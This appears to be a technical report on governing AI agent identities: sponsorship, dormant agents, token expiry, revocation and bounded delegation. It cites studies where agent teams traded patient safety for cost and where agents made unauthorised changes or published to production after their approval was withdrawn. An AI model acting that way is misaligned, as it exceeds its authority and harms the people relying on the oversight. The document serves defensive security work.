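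| Who can hold the role | People and programs | People and some kinds of group | One person |
| Can change settings and credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Can disable or delete the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can re-enable or restore it | Yes | No | No |
| Can request access for it | Not part of the role | Yes | Only for the agent's user account |

Microsoft's documentation used to list re-enabling agents among the sponsor's powers. A September edit removed that power from the list, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an entry in a third-party change log. If the head of accounts disables the invoice agent by mistake on the day payments are due, she now needs an owner to re-enable it. Owners are optional, so if the agent has none, she needs an administrator. The restriction still seems sensible, because it prevents a sponsor from restarting an agent that the security team has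 shut down.

Entra requires every new agent identity to have a sponsor, a user or group responsible for the agent. If an employee creates one through an application without naming a sponsor, the employee becomes the sponsor. Microsoft exempts administrators from this default so that they don't end up responsible for every agent they set up for others. A program that creates agents by itself has to name a user or group as the sponsor, but if it creates agents for a whole department, it could put the same name on all of them.

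### When the sponsor leaves

If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers their agents to the sponsor's manager, "ensuring there is always a human accountable", in Microsoft's words. Entra does less for guest accounts, which belong to people from other companies. An administrator can name a new sponsor for those accounts as part of the departure process, according to Microsoft's *Sponsors field for B2B users*.

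By default, however, nobody tells the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, a guide for administrators, warns that the agents "silently transfer" and keep running with whatever permissions they had. The remedy is a lifecycle workflow, a series of steps that Entra carries out when an employee changes jobs or leaves. Microsoft offers three steps for sponsors: emailing the manager, emailing any co-sponsors and transferring the sponsorships to the manager. Companies need a workflow for job changes too, because an accountant who moves to sales may still sponsor agents she no longer thinks about.

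Suppose a company closes a team of eight people who each sponsored fifty agents. Their manager inherits all 400. An email announcing the transfer helps, but the people who could have quickly explained the agents have gone. If it takes the manager ten minutes to find out what an agent does and whether anyone uses it, reviewing them all takes about 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks. If the manager leaves a month later, the agents pass to a director, who probably knows even less about them.

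The manager's formal accountability has some value, because an investigator who sees one of the 400 agents changing bank details at night can call the manager, who can disable it at once. But the manager can't answer for the purpose of an agent they have never heard of, so until they have reviewed the agents, the company has little more than a name on record.

The automatic transfer can even hide orphaned agents, because a company that looks for them by searching for empty sponsor fields will find very few, however many agents nobody looks after. If Entra left the field empty, the 400 agents would at least appear in that search. It would be better to make the transfer provisional, so that an inherited agent stops after thirty days unless the manager confirms it. Some of the stopped agents would turn out to be needed, so the company would have to check beforehand for any that payments or deliveries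 depend on. Complaints from users would soon identify the others.

A company can also delete personal agents when their makers leave, as Microsoft's IT department does, so that only agents shared by a team need a new sponsor.

### Ownership by a team or by one approver

The company could instead make the whole accounts team the sponsor. Entra accepts groups as sponsors, though not as owners, and gives every member the sponsor's rights. Some groups update their membership automatically, so the company doesn't have to transfer sponsorship when one accountant replaces another. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups.

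A team is less likely than one person to disappear or forget what the agent is for. But if fifteen accountants receive the same notice about an agent, each may assume that another will deal with it. The two-owner rule in Microsoft's IT department covers holidays and departures without spreading responsibility across a whole team.

McGuinness's mission draft makes one person accountable for each approval. This is clearer than either of Entra's arrangements, because that person approved a particular task and could see its limits. They are responsible only for that task, though, so the agent still needs a sponsor to decide whether it should exist between missions.

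Under the draft, the mission record is fixed, so if Alice leaves in October, the company cannot replace her name with her manager's. It must either leave the mission running under her name or revoke it and have someone approve a new one. Approving a new mission takes more work than Entra's transfer, but the new approver has to look at the task.

### Does naming someone change what gets done?

The best controlled evidence on this question comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) made different team members responsible for safety and measured the results. Because those members were agents rather than human owners, the experiment is only indirect evidence about sponsors.

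In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

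average cost ≥ (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, and the researchers measured how far they sacrificed safety to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task to either a single agent or a team of nine. The team's project manager, also an AI agent, divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The researchers tried five models and ran each arrangement about thirty times per model.

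The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about five points with the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then had the project manager make one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, about the same gain as from using a single agent. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

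Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report any safety concern to the project manager, which decided what to do. The first arrangement resembles a group sponsor, and the second resembles a distant manager who depends on others to report problems. The comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to prefer one named person who is close to the work.

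The agents' transcripts suggest why the lead helped. A separate AI model read them and recorded whether any agent had done each of three things: tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Ordinary teams did these things less often than single agents. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, 84% of the difference between teams and single agents disappeared, as did 76% of the lead's benefit. They caution that these percentages do not prove cause, because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.

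The benefit varied widely. A safety lead added 79 points with Mythos Preview and nothing with Opus 4.1, whose teams had only a small gap to close. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles without promoting misinformation. A lead alone added 1.5 points, which could be chance, while a lead with a safety specification added 8.5. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's.

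The experiment also does not separate the effect of the title from the effect of the power that came with it. The safety lead could rewrite any file, whereas a sponsor can stop an agent but cannot change its settings. The lead also looked after one small program rather than 400 agents. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including a 1968 study of bystanders in emergencies, so a similar effect among sponsors is plausible, though its size could be quite different.

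### Disabling agents that have stopped acting

A company can detect an inactive agent even if nobody is looking after it. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) describes Microsoft's ready-made policy for this. Entra notifies the agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days, and deletes it after 455 days.

The policy is off until a company turns it on. The company cannot change the policy's actions or dates, but it can exclude particular agents and supply a fallback address for notices about agents with no owner or sponsor. The policy costs nothing extra but is still in preview, and Microsoft does not recommend previews of this kind for production work. Bradley, a technical architect who specialises in Entra, recommends turning it on anyway, after checking for seasonal agents and missing ownership records.

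A US military security rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025), requires ordinary accounts to be disabled after 35 days without use, far sooner than Microsoft's 90-day limit, because the owner of an unused account will not notice if an intruder starts using it. The same reasoning applies to agents, but a 35-day limit would disable every agent that works only once a quarter. Even under Microsoft's limit, an agent that works for the first five days of each quarter would trigger a notice every quarter and come within a few days of being disabled.

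If an agent that prepares the annual accounts finishes on 20 January, Entra sends a notice in late March and disables the agent around 20 April, even though the company will need it again the following January. The notice should prevent this, but only if the sponsor reads it and has an administrator exclude the agent. Otherwise, somebody discovers the problem at the busiest time of the year. The agent should still be recoverable then, because it isn't deleted until about fifteen months after its last activity.

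The policy also fails in the opposite way, by missing agents that stay active after they are no longer needed. Suppose a company cancels a warehouse project, but an agent keeps checking the project's order system every morning for new deliveries. Each check counts as activity, so Entra never sends a notice. The agent could keep its access for years, and a shorter limit would not help unless it were less than a day. If someone reuses the old system for another project, the agent may start acting on those orders.

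Some idle agents are also hard to find because they use accounts that remain active. Unpublished agents in a Foundry project share one identity, so a single busy agent can make all the others look active. An agent that uses an employee's own account is even harder to judge, because the account shows activity whenever the employee works. According to Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, such agents, which run on employees' computers, make up 68.6% of all agents in its customers' systems. An inactivity policy for agent identities does not cover them.

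### Asking whether the agent is still needed

A company can instead ask each agent's sponsor at regular intervals whether to keep it. The sponsor may know things that don't appear in a record of when the agent last acted. For example, the head of accounts knows that the year-end agent has work to do in January, and the manager of the warehouse project knows that the project is over.

| Agent | Inactivity policy | Sponsor's confirmation |
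|---|---|---|
| Pays invoices every day | Keeps it | Keeps it, at the cost of a question |
| Prepares the annual accounts | Disables it by mistake, unless someone excludes it | Keeps it, if the sponsor remembers it |
| Checks daily for a cancelled project | Keeps it by mistake | Stops it, if the sponsor knows about the project |
| Built for a trial and then forgotten | Disables it | Stops it, unless the sponsor agrees without looking |

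Confirmation is reliable only if the sponsor knows what the agents are doing. The manager with 400 inherited agents may not know that the warehouse agent exists, let alone that its project has ended. A busy manager also has a strong incentive to approve all 400, because that takes a few minutes and causes no complaints, while stopping the wrong agent may interrupt somebody's work.

The default when a sponsor doesn't reply matters as much as the question itself. If agents keep running by default, the warehouse agent will stay active through every review its sponsor ignores. But if they stop by default, an agent needed for the annual accounts may be shut down because someone missed an email in August. A company could vary the default by what the agent does, stopping an unconfirmed research assistant after two weeks but having someone phone before stopping any agent that pays suppliers.

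Microsoft has only recently begun to automate these reviews. In an online discussion on 12 May, Microsoft (2026) staff said companies could require sponsors or owners to check their agents periodically, but that these reviews were "handled manually" for now. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the company has since added policies, also in preview, that can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. They can also give people a grace period before Entra acts against an agent. Bradley notes that these custom policies require a paid licence, unlike the fixed inactivity policy.

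The two methods work better together. Inactivity is very easy to measure, and checking for it first can clear out abandoned trials, so sponsors can concentrate on active agents, especially those that can change records or spend money. Suppose 250 of the manager's 400 agents have done nothing for 90 days. Disabling those after a quick check for seasonal work would leave 150. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours instead of the 67 needed for all 400. The review would also be easier if each question included the agent's recent activity and the names of people who had used its results. For example, the manager could judge an agent more easily from "checked an empty order list 90 times and changed nothing" than from the name "warehouse-agent-2".

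### How many agents are orphaned or dormant

The most widely quoted measurement comes from Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents. It reports that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" have never been used but still have active access. The term covers chatbots, such as custom GPTs, Microsoft Copilot agents and Claude Projects, that employees have connected to company systems.

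Token Security's figure comes from chatbots found in its customers' systems, which makes it better evidence than a survey of managers' opinions. But the company does not publish how many customers or chatbots the figure covers, or when it collected the data. Its customers also chose to buy such a product, so they may have more agents than most companies, or watch them more closely.

The 65.4% figure covers only chatbots, so it doesn't show that two thirds of all agents are dormant. If 68.6% of the customers' agents run on employees' computers, chatbots can make up at most the remaining 31.4%. Assuming both percentages describe the same customers, never-used chatbots are at most 0.654 × 31.4%, or about a fifth, of all the agents. The total share of dormant agents could be higher or lower. "Never used" leaves out a chatbot that someone tried once and abandoned, but includes one made yesterday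 that will be used tomorrow.

An unused chatbot acts only when someone prompts it, so the danger is that the wrong person may do so. Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation, and that 51% of the actions these chatbots take in outside systems rely on fixed credentials written into their settings. An attacker who gets into one employee's account could therefore use a forgotten chatbot to reach a sales database that the employee has no right to open. Removing these chatbots should be easier than removing an old service account, because hardly anyone will miss a chatbot that has never been used.

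Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compares idle agents with dormant service accounts and forgotten API keys in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. Apelblat argues that ownership is often less clear for agents because business users create many of them outside central IT and security teams. This is plausible, but Apelblat gives no dormancy rate for service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 51% of organisations have no formal process for revoking long-lived machine credentials, though this doesn't measure how many accounts are unused. The figure shows that companies had trouble retiring old access before agents arrived, but not whether agents have made the problem worse.

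There is even less evidence on orphaned agents. Token Security says that "in some cases nobody owns" the inactive chatbots, but not how many. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management*, which also gives no numbers, warns that without active management, companies create agents but rarely retire them, and employees leave without anyone reassigning their agents.

A company could check whether sponsors know their agents by choosing 100 agents at random and asking each one's sponsor what the agent does and who would notice if it stopped. This would reveal more than counting empty sponsor fields, because the automatic transfer fills those fields. If sponsors could not answer for 30 of the agents, roughly 30% of the fleet, give or take nine percentage points, would have a named sponsor but no accountable owner in practice.

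## When should an agent's authority end?

If nobody actually looks after an agent, nobody is likely to withdraw its authority, so that authority has to end some other way. In a blog post, Okta, which sells identity software, describes a hypothetical audit in which an agent was still reading customer data on day 45, although its task had ended on day 10 and the employee involved had left on day 30. The company's only explanation is that the agent's token was valid for 90 days.

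This company used a time limit. It could also have ended the agent's authority when the task ended, or when a particular event occurred, such as the employee's departure. A time limit takes effect even if nobody notices that the task has ended or the employee has left, but somebody has to guess in advance how long the agent will need. The end of the task is the most accurate trigger, but somebody has to report it, as the boardroom example showed. The personnel system already records departures, so a company can end the agent's authority automatically when an employee leaves if it has connected that system to the one that controls access.

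Okta's real example is the theft of access tokens from Salesloft Drift, a marketing service with an AI chat agent. In August 2025, attackers used the stolen tokens to reach the data of more than 700 organisations. Many of the tokens were months old and still worked. Okta doesn't say how many of those organisations had stopped using Drift, so the case is better evidence against long-lived tokens than for ending an agent's authority when its task ends.

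An agent's authority may also need to end after events that hardly matter for a service account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists a changed prompt or model, the removal of a tool, and false information planted in the agent's memory. If a vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent, the agent keeps its name, certificate and permissions, but it may no longer behave as it did when the finance director approved it.

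*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes that each grant of authority record a measurement of the agent at the time of approval and a range of permitted changes, which together determine whether the authority is still valid. The range is hard to set. An approver who permits every model update gains little from the check, but permitting none means approving the whole fleet again after each update.

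### Why silence should end a right

Leases come from research on file servers. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a contract that gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period ...". Workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and a copy became outdated if somebody changed the original. Under a ten-second lease, the server could not change the file during that time without the workstation's consent. The workstation could use its copy for those ten seconds without checking with the server, but then had to renew the lease before using the copy again.

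If the workstation crashed or the network failed, the server waited until the lease ran out and then made the change, without needing to find out why the workstation was silent. A lease on an agent's authority works the same way. If the sponsor is away or a message gets lost, the lease runs out unrenewed and the agent loses its access. If a permission has no end date, a lost revocation message leaves the agent with access indefinitely.

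Shorter leases need more renewals. If N machines each use a right R times a second and a lease lasts t seconds, then

renewals per second = N × R / (1 + R × t)

because each renewal covers the use that prompted it and about R × t more. In Gray and Cheriton's system, a workstation read files 0.864 times a second, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth of what checking every read would have required. The server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Most of the saving came from the first few seconds.

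Leases need reasonably accurate clocks. A payment system whose clock is ten minutes slow will accept a token for ten minutes after it should have expired. Stopping an agent can also cause harm. While a workstation that loses its lease can request another, an invoice agent that loses its access halfway through a payment run may leave suppliers unpaid.

### How long a token should last

Suppose a company has 200,000 continuously active agents with one token each. If tokens last an hour, the server has to issue about 56 every second (200,000 / 3,600). Five-minute tokens raise this to about 667 per second.

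If the company revokes an agent's authority but the systems the agent uses check only the token's signature and expiry time, the agent keeps its access until the token expires. That can take up to the token's full lifetime, and takes half of it on average if the revocation comes at a random moment. The table assumes that the agent makes one call a second.

| Token lifetime | Tokens issued per second | Most calls after revocation | Average calls after revocation |
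|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 2 | 100,800 | 50,400 |
| 1 hour | 56 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 667 | 300 | 150 |
| 10 seconds | 20,000 | 10 | 5 |

Cutting the lifetime to a twelfth therefore cuts the extra calls to a twelfth and multiplies the server's work by twelve. The benefit depends on what the calls do. Reading the canteen menu 300 more times does no harm, but 300 extra payments of 5,000 euros add up to 1.5 million euros.

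The averages also hold only if tokens expire at different times. If a deployment starts all 200,000 agents at 9:00, they will all request new five-minute tokens at 9:05. Administrators can avoid this by varying the lifetimes slightly.

### Asking the issuer or waiting for a message

A system can close the gap by checking with the server that issued a token whether the token is still valid. OAuth's standard query for this is called introspection. If every call triggered a query, the company's agents would generate 200,000 queries a second, 300 times the load of issuing five-minute tokens. Microsoft's Entra does not offer introspection. According to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the security consultancy ERNW, Microsoft considers a query for every call too expensive. A company whose identity system supports introspection could use it only for payments,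 which would generate 200 queries a second if one call in a thousand is a payment.

Alternatively, the issuer can send a message when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for delivering these messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what they can report. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. If a company disables 100 agents a day and notifies 50 systems each time, it sends 5,000 messages a day, compared with about 17 billion queries if it checked every call.

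Microsoft's version is called Continuous Access Evaluation. When an administrator revokes Anna's sessions, Entra notifies the mail system. The next time her mail program presents its token, the mail system rejects the token even though it has not expired, and tells the program to get a new one. Entra then makes Anna log in again.

ERNW tested how well this works with user accounts and found that 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it could check, about 4.5%, supported the feature. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times. With a five-minute delay, a revoked agent making one call a second could still make 300 calls. A five-minute token would allow just as many, but the server would have to issue tokens more often.

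Microsoft's continuous access evaluation protects programs less than people. For programs, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in Microsoft's cloud, according to *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. It revokes access only when somebody disables or deletes the program's account or Entra rates the account as high risk. ERNW found no public way for other companies to connect their own systems, so an invoice agent's bank could not receive revocation messages.

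The standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in risk level, but none specifically for a finished task or a replaced model. An issuer could report either as a revoked session and explain the reason in a text field. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), a July draft that sets minimum requirements for products to work together, covers only sessions, credentials and devices. McGuinness has put messages about missions in a companion draft.

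Messages can also fail to arrive. Gray and Cheriton criticised this weakness in the Andrew file system, which notified workstations when files changed instead of letting their rights to use saved copies expire. A workstation that missed the message could keep using an old copy, so it also checked with the server every ten minutes. Microsoft lets tokens covered by Continuous Access Evaluation last up to 28 hours, so a missed message can go uncorrected for much longer. Microsoft says the longer tokens make applications more stable "without affecting security posture", but that is true only if every important event triggers a message and every message arrives. In ERNW's sample, only 7 of the 33 services issued the longer tokens, and ERNW recommends a setting that returns them to 60 to 90 minutes. Pushed messages are better used to shorten the usual delay than to justify longer tokens.

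### Tokens, permissions and missions expire separately

A token's expiry can mislead an auditor because the permission and the task behind it may have different end dates, or none.

| What expires | Usual lifetime | Who renews it | What renewal should confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Minutes or hours | Software | The agent has proved its identity and still has permission |
| Permission | Weeks or months | A sponsor, often with an approver | Somebody still wants the agent to have this access |
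| Mission | As long as the task | A person, by approving a new mission | Somebody still wants the work done |

Suppose the warehouse agent that checks for orders on a cancelled project runs continuously with five-minute tokens. The server issues it 288 tokens a day, and every log entry is correct. An auditor who checks only token lifetimes will conclude that the company controls the agent tightly. Gray and Cheriton noticed a similar problem with workstations that renewed leases early to save time. An idle workstation kept renewing leases on files nobody was reading.

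The remedy is to make each renewal depend on the level above it. McGuinness's missions already work this way for tokens. The server has to check the mission and issue the token in a single step, so that the mission cannot be revoked between the two. If a system uses introspection to check an otherwise valid token for a revoked mission, the server reports that the authority has ended and why.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to authority that is needed for a long time. A controller renews the authority at intervals and logs each renewal, instead of making one long grant. This helps only if the controller sometimes refuses, because authority that is always renewed is effectively permanent.

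Some permissions begin as a user's casual approval. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) analyses the code of eight production agents and finds that they store users' approvals as rules for later use. When a user approves a chmod command, which changes who can read or run a file, one implementation stores a rule for chmod in general. The user may have had only one file in mind, but the rule can remain after that job is done.

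### Letting a permission lapse

Microsoft's access packages apply the lease to permissions. An administrator creates a package that can contain group memberships, directory roles and permissions to use particular APIs. The administrator then sets who may request it, whether requests need one, two or three stages of approval, and how long the access lasts.

Suppose the package lets the invoice agent read the supplier mailbox for 90 days. The agent can request the package programmatically, its sponsor can request it for the agent, or an administrator can assign it directly. The 90 days begin once any approvers have agreed. Shortly before they end, Entra warns the sponsor, who can request an extension if the policy allows one. The extension may need approval again. Microsoft says that if the sponsor does nothing, the assignment expires and the agent loses access.

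This default is safer than the one for departing sponsors, where Entra passes their agents to a manager and the agents keep running. If a manager inherits 400 agents and ignores every message, the agents will eventually lose the access they got through packages.

Agents may keep access from other sources after an access package expires. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* warns that permissions granted directly to an agent last indefinitely. Packages for agents also cannot include roles in SAP, a widely used business system, or in SharePoint sites, so a company has to manage those separately. Microsoft says changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, so access that depends on a group may outlast the package.

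### The case against short expiry

Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". It gives no figures, but shorter lifetimes could reduce reliability by making more agents stop when the server that issues tokens fails. If the server failed for ten minutes and agents renewed only when their tokens expired, all 200,000 agents would stop with five-minute tokens, about 33,000 with one-hour tokens, and about 1,200 with 28-hour tokens.

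Agents with longer tokens can keep working through a ten-minute failure of the server that issues them if they renew early. If agents replace one-hour tokens after thirty minutes, every agent has at least thirty minutes left when the server fails, and none stops. Five-minute tokens would expire before the server recovered, however early agents renewed them. A company that wants tokens this short needs a very reliable server, probably with a second one ready to take over.

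Certificates that people renew by hand can cause outages too, but this is partly an argument for shorter lifetimes. Suppose the invoice agent connects to the bank with a one-year certificate, and the renewal reminder goes to an engineer who has left. When the certificate expires, payments stop although nobody has changed anything, and the people on duty may never have renewed one before. Software renews fifteen-minute certificates from SPIRE all day, so a fault in renewal shows up almost at once. The issuer still has longer-lived certificates and keys of its own, and if one of those lapses, every agent that relies on the issuer can stop working.

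Renewing permissions takes people's time. If all 200,000 agents have one 90-day package each, about 2,200 packages need renewal every day. At two minutes per decision, that is 74 hours of work a day, or about nine people's full-time work. This may be manageable if it is spread across thousands of sponsors. But if most sponsors approve renewals without reviewing them, a 90-day lease adds work without removing much access.

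Companies could set shorter leases for riskier permissions and ask sponsors to review fewer permissions. An agent that has not used its permission to change bank details for 90 days could lose it automatically, leaving its sponsor to decide only about the permissions it does use. Yearly renewal is enough for low-risk permissions, such as those for the canteen menu.

### When authority ends in mid-task

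Short leases also make an agent more likely to lose its authority partway through a job. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested how agents respond when that happens. Five models each worked on eighteen tasks that involved changing records on local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held. After the agent's first preparatory step or write, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact that the approval depended on.

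One group of agents received no signal, a second received a notice, and a third could query the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service did not check for one.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status query available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
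| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. In the first column, many of the agents had no way to discover the change, so those results are weak evidence of whether they would obey. In the last column, which is more informative, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did in only 12. A company cannot count on an agent to check whether it still has authority, but telling it directly worked very well with the three stronger models.

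The service itself can also check authority in the same step as it makes the change. Santos-Grueiro found that this blocked every unauthorised change, as it was designed to. In a separate experiment, agents fixed software bugs and published the result after approval to publish to production, the live system, had been silently withdrawn. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all twelve runs without a check and in none of the twelve runs with one. In eleven of the runs with a check, they instead published to a test area, which their instructions named as the fallback. A refusal therefore seems to work better if the agent also knows what it may still do.

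*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request that another service has already accepted. If the invoice agent schedules a payment for Friday and the company revokes its token on Thursday, the bank may still pay. Authority can also run out through use. If the agent has permission to make one payment and the bank's reply never arrives, the agent can't tell whether trying again would pay the supplier twice, even though its token is still valid.

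Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to establish that no further action can happen under withdrawn authority. The company first records that the authority has ended, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every system that could still act then blocks requests that depend on the old authority and accounts for work it has already accepted. In scripted tests without real outside services, neither cancelling the task nor recording the end of authority was enough to stop a scheduled action, but adding the blocks stopped it.

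If an outside service cannot report pending actions, block them or confirm that they have finished, the method gives no assurance about that service unless the authority it holds also expires. The company could get that assurance for Friday's payment if the bank accepted orders that lapse unless someone confirms them on the day.

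## How far may an agent pass on its authority?

Ending an agent's authority is harder if the agent has already passed some of it on. Service accounts rarely raise this problem. A nightly invoice script may call other programs, but an administrator gave each of them an account in advance, and their number doesn't change from day to day. An agent, however, can create helpers in the middle of a task, decide what each one does and let them create helpers of their own.

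If an agent starts ten helpers, each of those starts ten, and each of those starts ten more, the agent has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants. Even if only one helper in a thousand misreads its instructions, the company should expect an average of about one mistake per run of the task.

Bucci and colleagues argue that forbidding agents to delegate leads to shared credentials. If the invoice agent can't give a helper a token that only allows it to read delivery notes, whoever builds the system may let the helper use the agent's own token, which also allows payments.

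Most proposals instead call for bounded delegation. A helper gets no more authority than the agent that started it, and for no longer, and each grant is recorded so that it can be traced back to a person. Suppose the finance director lets the invoice agent read delivery notes and pay approved suppliers until 31 December. The agent starts a helper to check October's deliveries and lets it read that month's notes for an hour. The helper can let a helper of its own read some of those notes, but it can't pass on the right to pay suppliers, because it was never given that right. If either helper opens the wrong file, an investigator can follow the record back through the invoice agent to the director.

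*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with the link between the person and the first agent. It proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with one token that identifies the agent and another that connects it to the user and sets out what it may do. People could describe the limits in ordinary language, and software would translate them into access rules that someone can check. This gives the chain of delegation a firm starting point, but a company with 1,110 helpers also needs rules for every later link.

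### Narrowing through a server

OAuth already lets an agent pass on its authority. Under the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the invoice agent sends its token to the authorisation server, which issues a new one for the helper. The new token can list every actor so far, with the helper as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one.

This history helps investigators but doesn't restrict the helper. According to the standard, earlier actors are "informational only" and systems must not consider them when deciding on access. A bank that has barred the invoice agent from large payments therefore can't refuse the helper's payment just because the invoice agent appears in the history. The standard suggests limiting what a delegated token covers and how long it lasts, but much depends on the server's own policy. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token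 Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the standard has no common rules for extending the history from one exchange to the next or for checking it. The paper proposes six alternatives, which differ partly in how much of the history later systems can see.

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) turns the suggested limits into requirements. The server must refuse any permission that the parent's token lacks, and the new token must expire no later than the parent's and work only with the helper's own key. The profile recommends, but doesn't require, a limit on the length of the chain and a way to revoke everything that descends from one approval.

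McGuinness's mission draft has a more exact test, called the subset rule. The server may give a helper a permission only if that permission falls within one the mission already contains. The new permission must cover the same resource, or part of it if the mission allows that, and add no actions. It must also include every limit on the original permission, and each limit must be at least as strict.

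Alice's agent, whose mission covers third-quarter invoices, could give a helper access to August's invoices, or only to those for a single subsidiary. It couldn't give the helper access to June's invoices, or permission to read invoices without specifying a date range, because the rule treats a missing limit as no limit. The server would also reject changing a $500 ceiling to 400 euros, since the draft doesn't define how to convert currencies.

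A permission that meets the subset rule can be passed on only if it also has a delegation policy that allows it. In McGuinness's example, the agent may delegate reading invoices to other AI agents, up to two levels down, but may not delegate adjusting the books. When it requests a token for a helper called tool-runner-7, the server includes the permission to read invoices and leaves out the permission to adjust the books. The token still identifies Alice and the agent she approved, with tool-runner-7 as the current actor. A helper at the third level would get no token, because it would have no permissions left.

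With ten helpers per agent, the two-level limit reduces 1,110 descendants to 110. But McGuinness points out that it limits only the length of a chain, so the agent could still start 1,000 helpers at the first level. A company can prevent this by listing which helpers may receive a permission. It can also rely on the mission's token cap, which was 200 in Alice's case. Helpers' tokens count towards that cap, so an agent that starts too many helpers may be unable to renew its own token and finish the job.

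### Narrowing without a server

With all of these methods, an agent must send a request to the server each time it delegates. If 1,110 helpers use five-minute tokens, the server has to issue nearly four tokens a second for this one task, and no agent can delegate while the server is down. Some engineers would rather let agents narrow their tokens themselves.

Macaroons, an older kind of token, already allow this. The issuer uses a secret key to calculate a tag, a short string that proves the token is genuine. To narrow the token, its holder adds a restriction such as "August only", uses the old tag as the key for calculating a new one, and passes the token on with only the new tag. The helper can't remove the restriction because it can't work out the old tag from the new one. To check the token, a system repeats the whole calculation, starting from the secret key. *Agent Delegation Chain*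 (Asor, 2026) notes the drawback that every system that checks macaroons must have the key that makes them. A supplier that could check the company's macaroons could therefore also forge them.

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) replaces the shared secret with signatures. Each token contains its holder's public key. When the invoice agent delegates, it writes a narrower token containing the helper's public key and signs it with its own private key. The helper presents the whole chain of tokens and proves that it has the private key for the last one. The bank needs only the original issuer's public key to check each signature and confirm that no token grants more authority, expires later or sets a higher limit on further delegation than the one before it. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar chain.

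| Method | Who makes sure a helper gets no more than its parent | Server needed for each delegation? | What the receiving system needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange alone | The server, if its policy requires it | Yes | Usually the server's public key |
| McGuinness's missions | The server, under the subset rule | Yes | The server's public key |
| Macaroons | The receiving system | No | The secret that made the original token |
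| Niyikiza's tokens | The receiving system | No | The issuer's public key and the whole chain |

Neil Madden objected on the OAuth mailing list that a macaroon's holder passes on only the restricted version, while Niyikiza's chain includes the broader parent tokens, which a helper might try to use. Niyikiza, replying as Niki (2026), answered that a copy of a parent token is useless without the parent's private key. This holds as long as agents keep their private keys secret. The Salesloft Drift theft showed the risk of delegated tokens that work for whoever has them.

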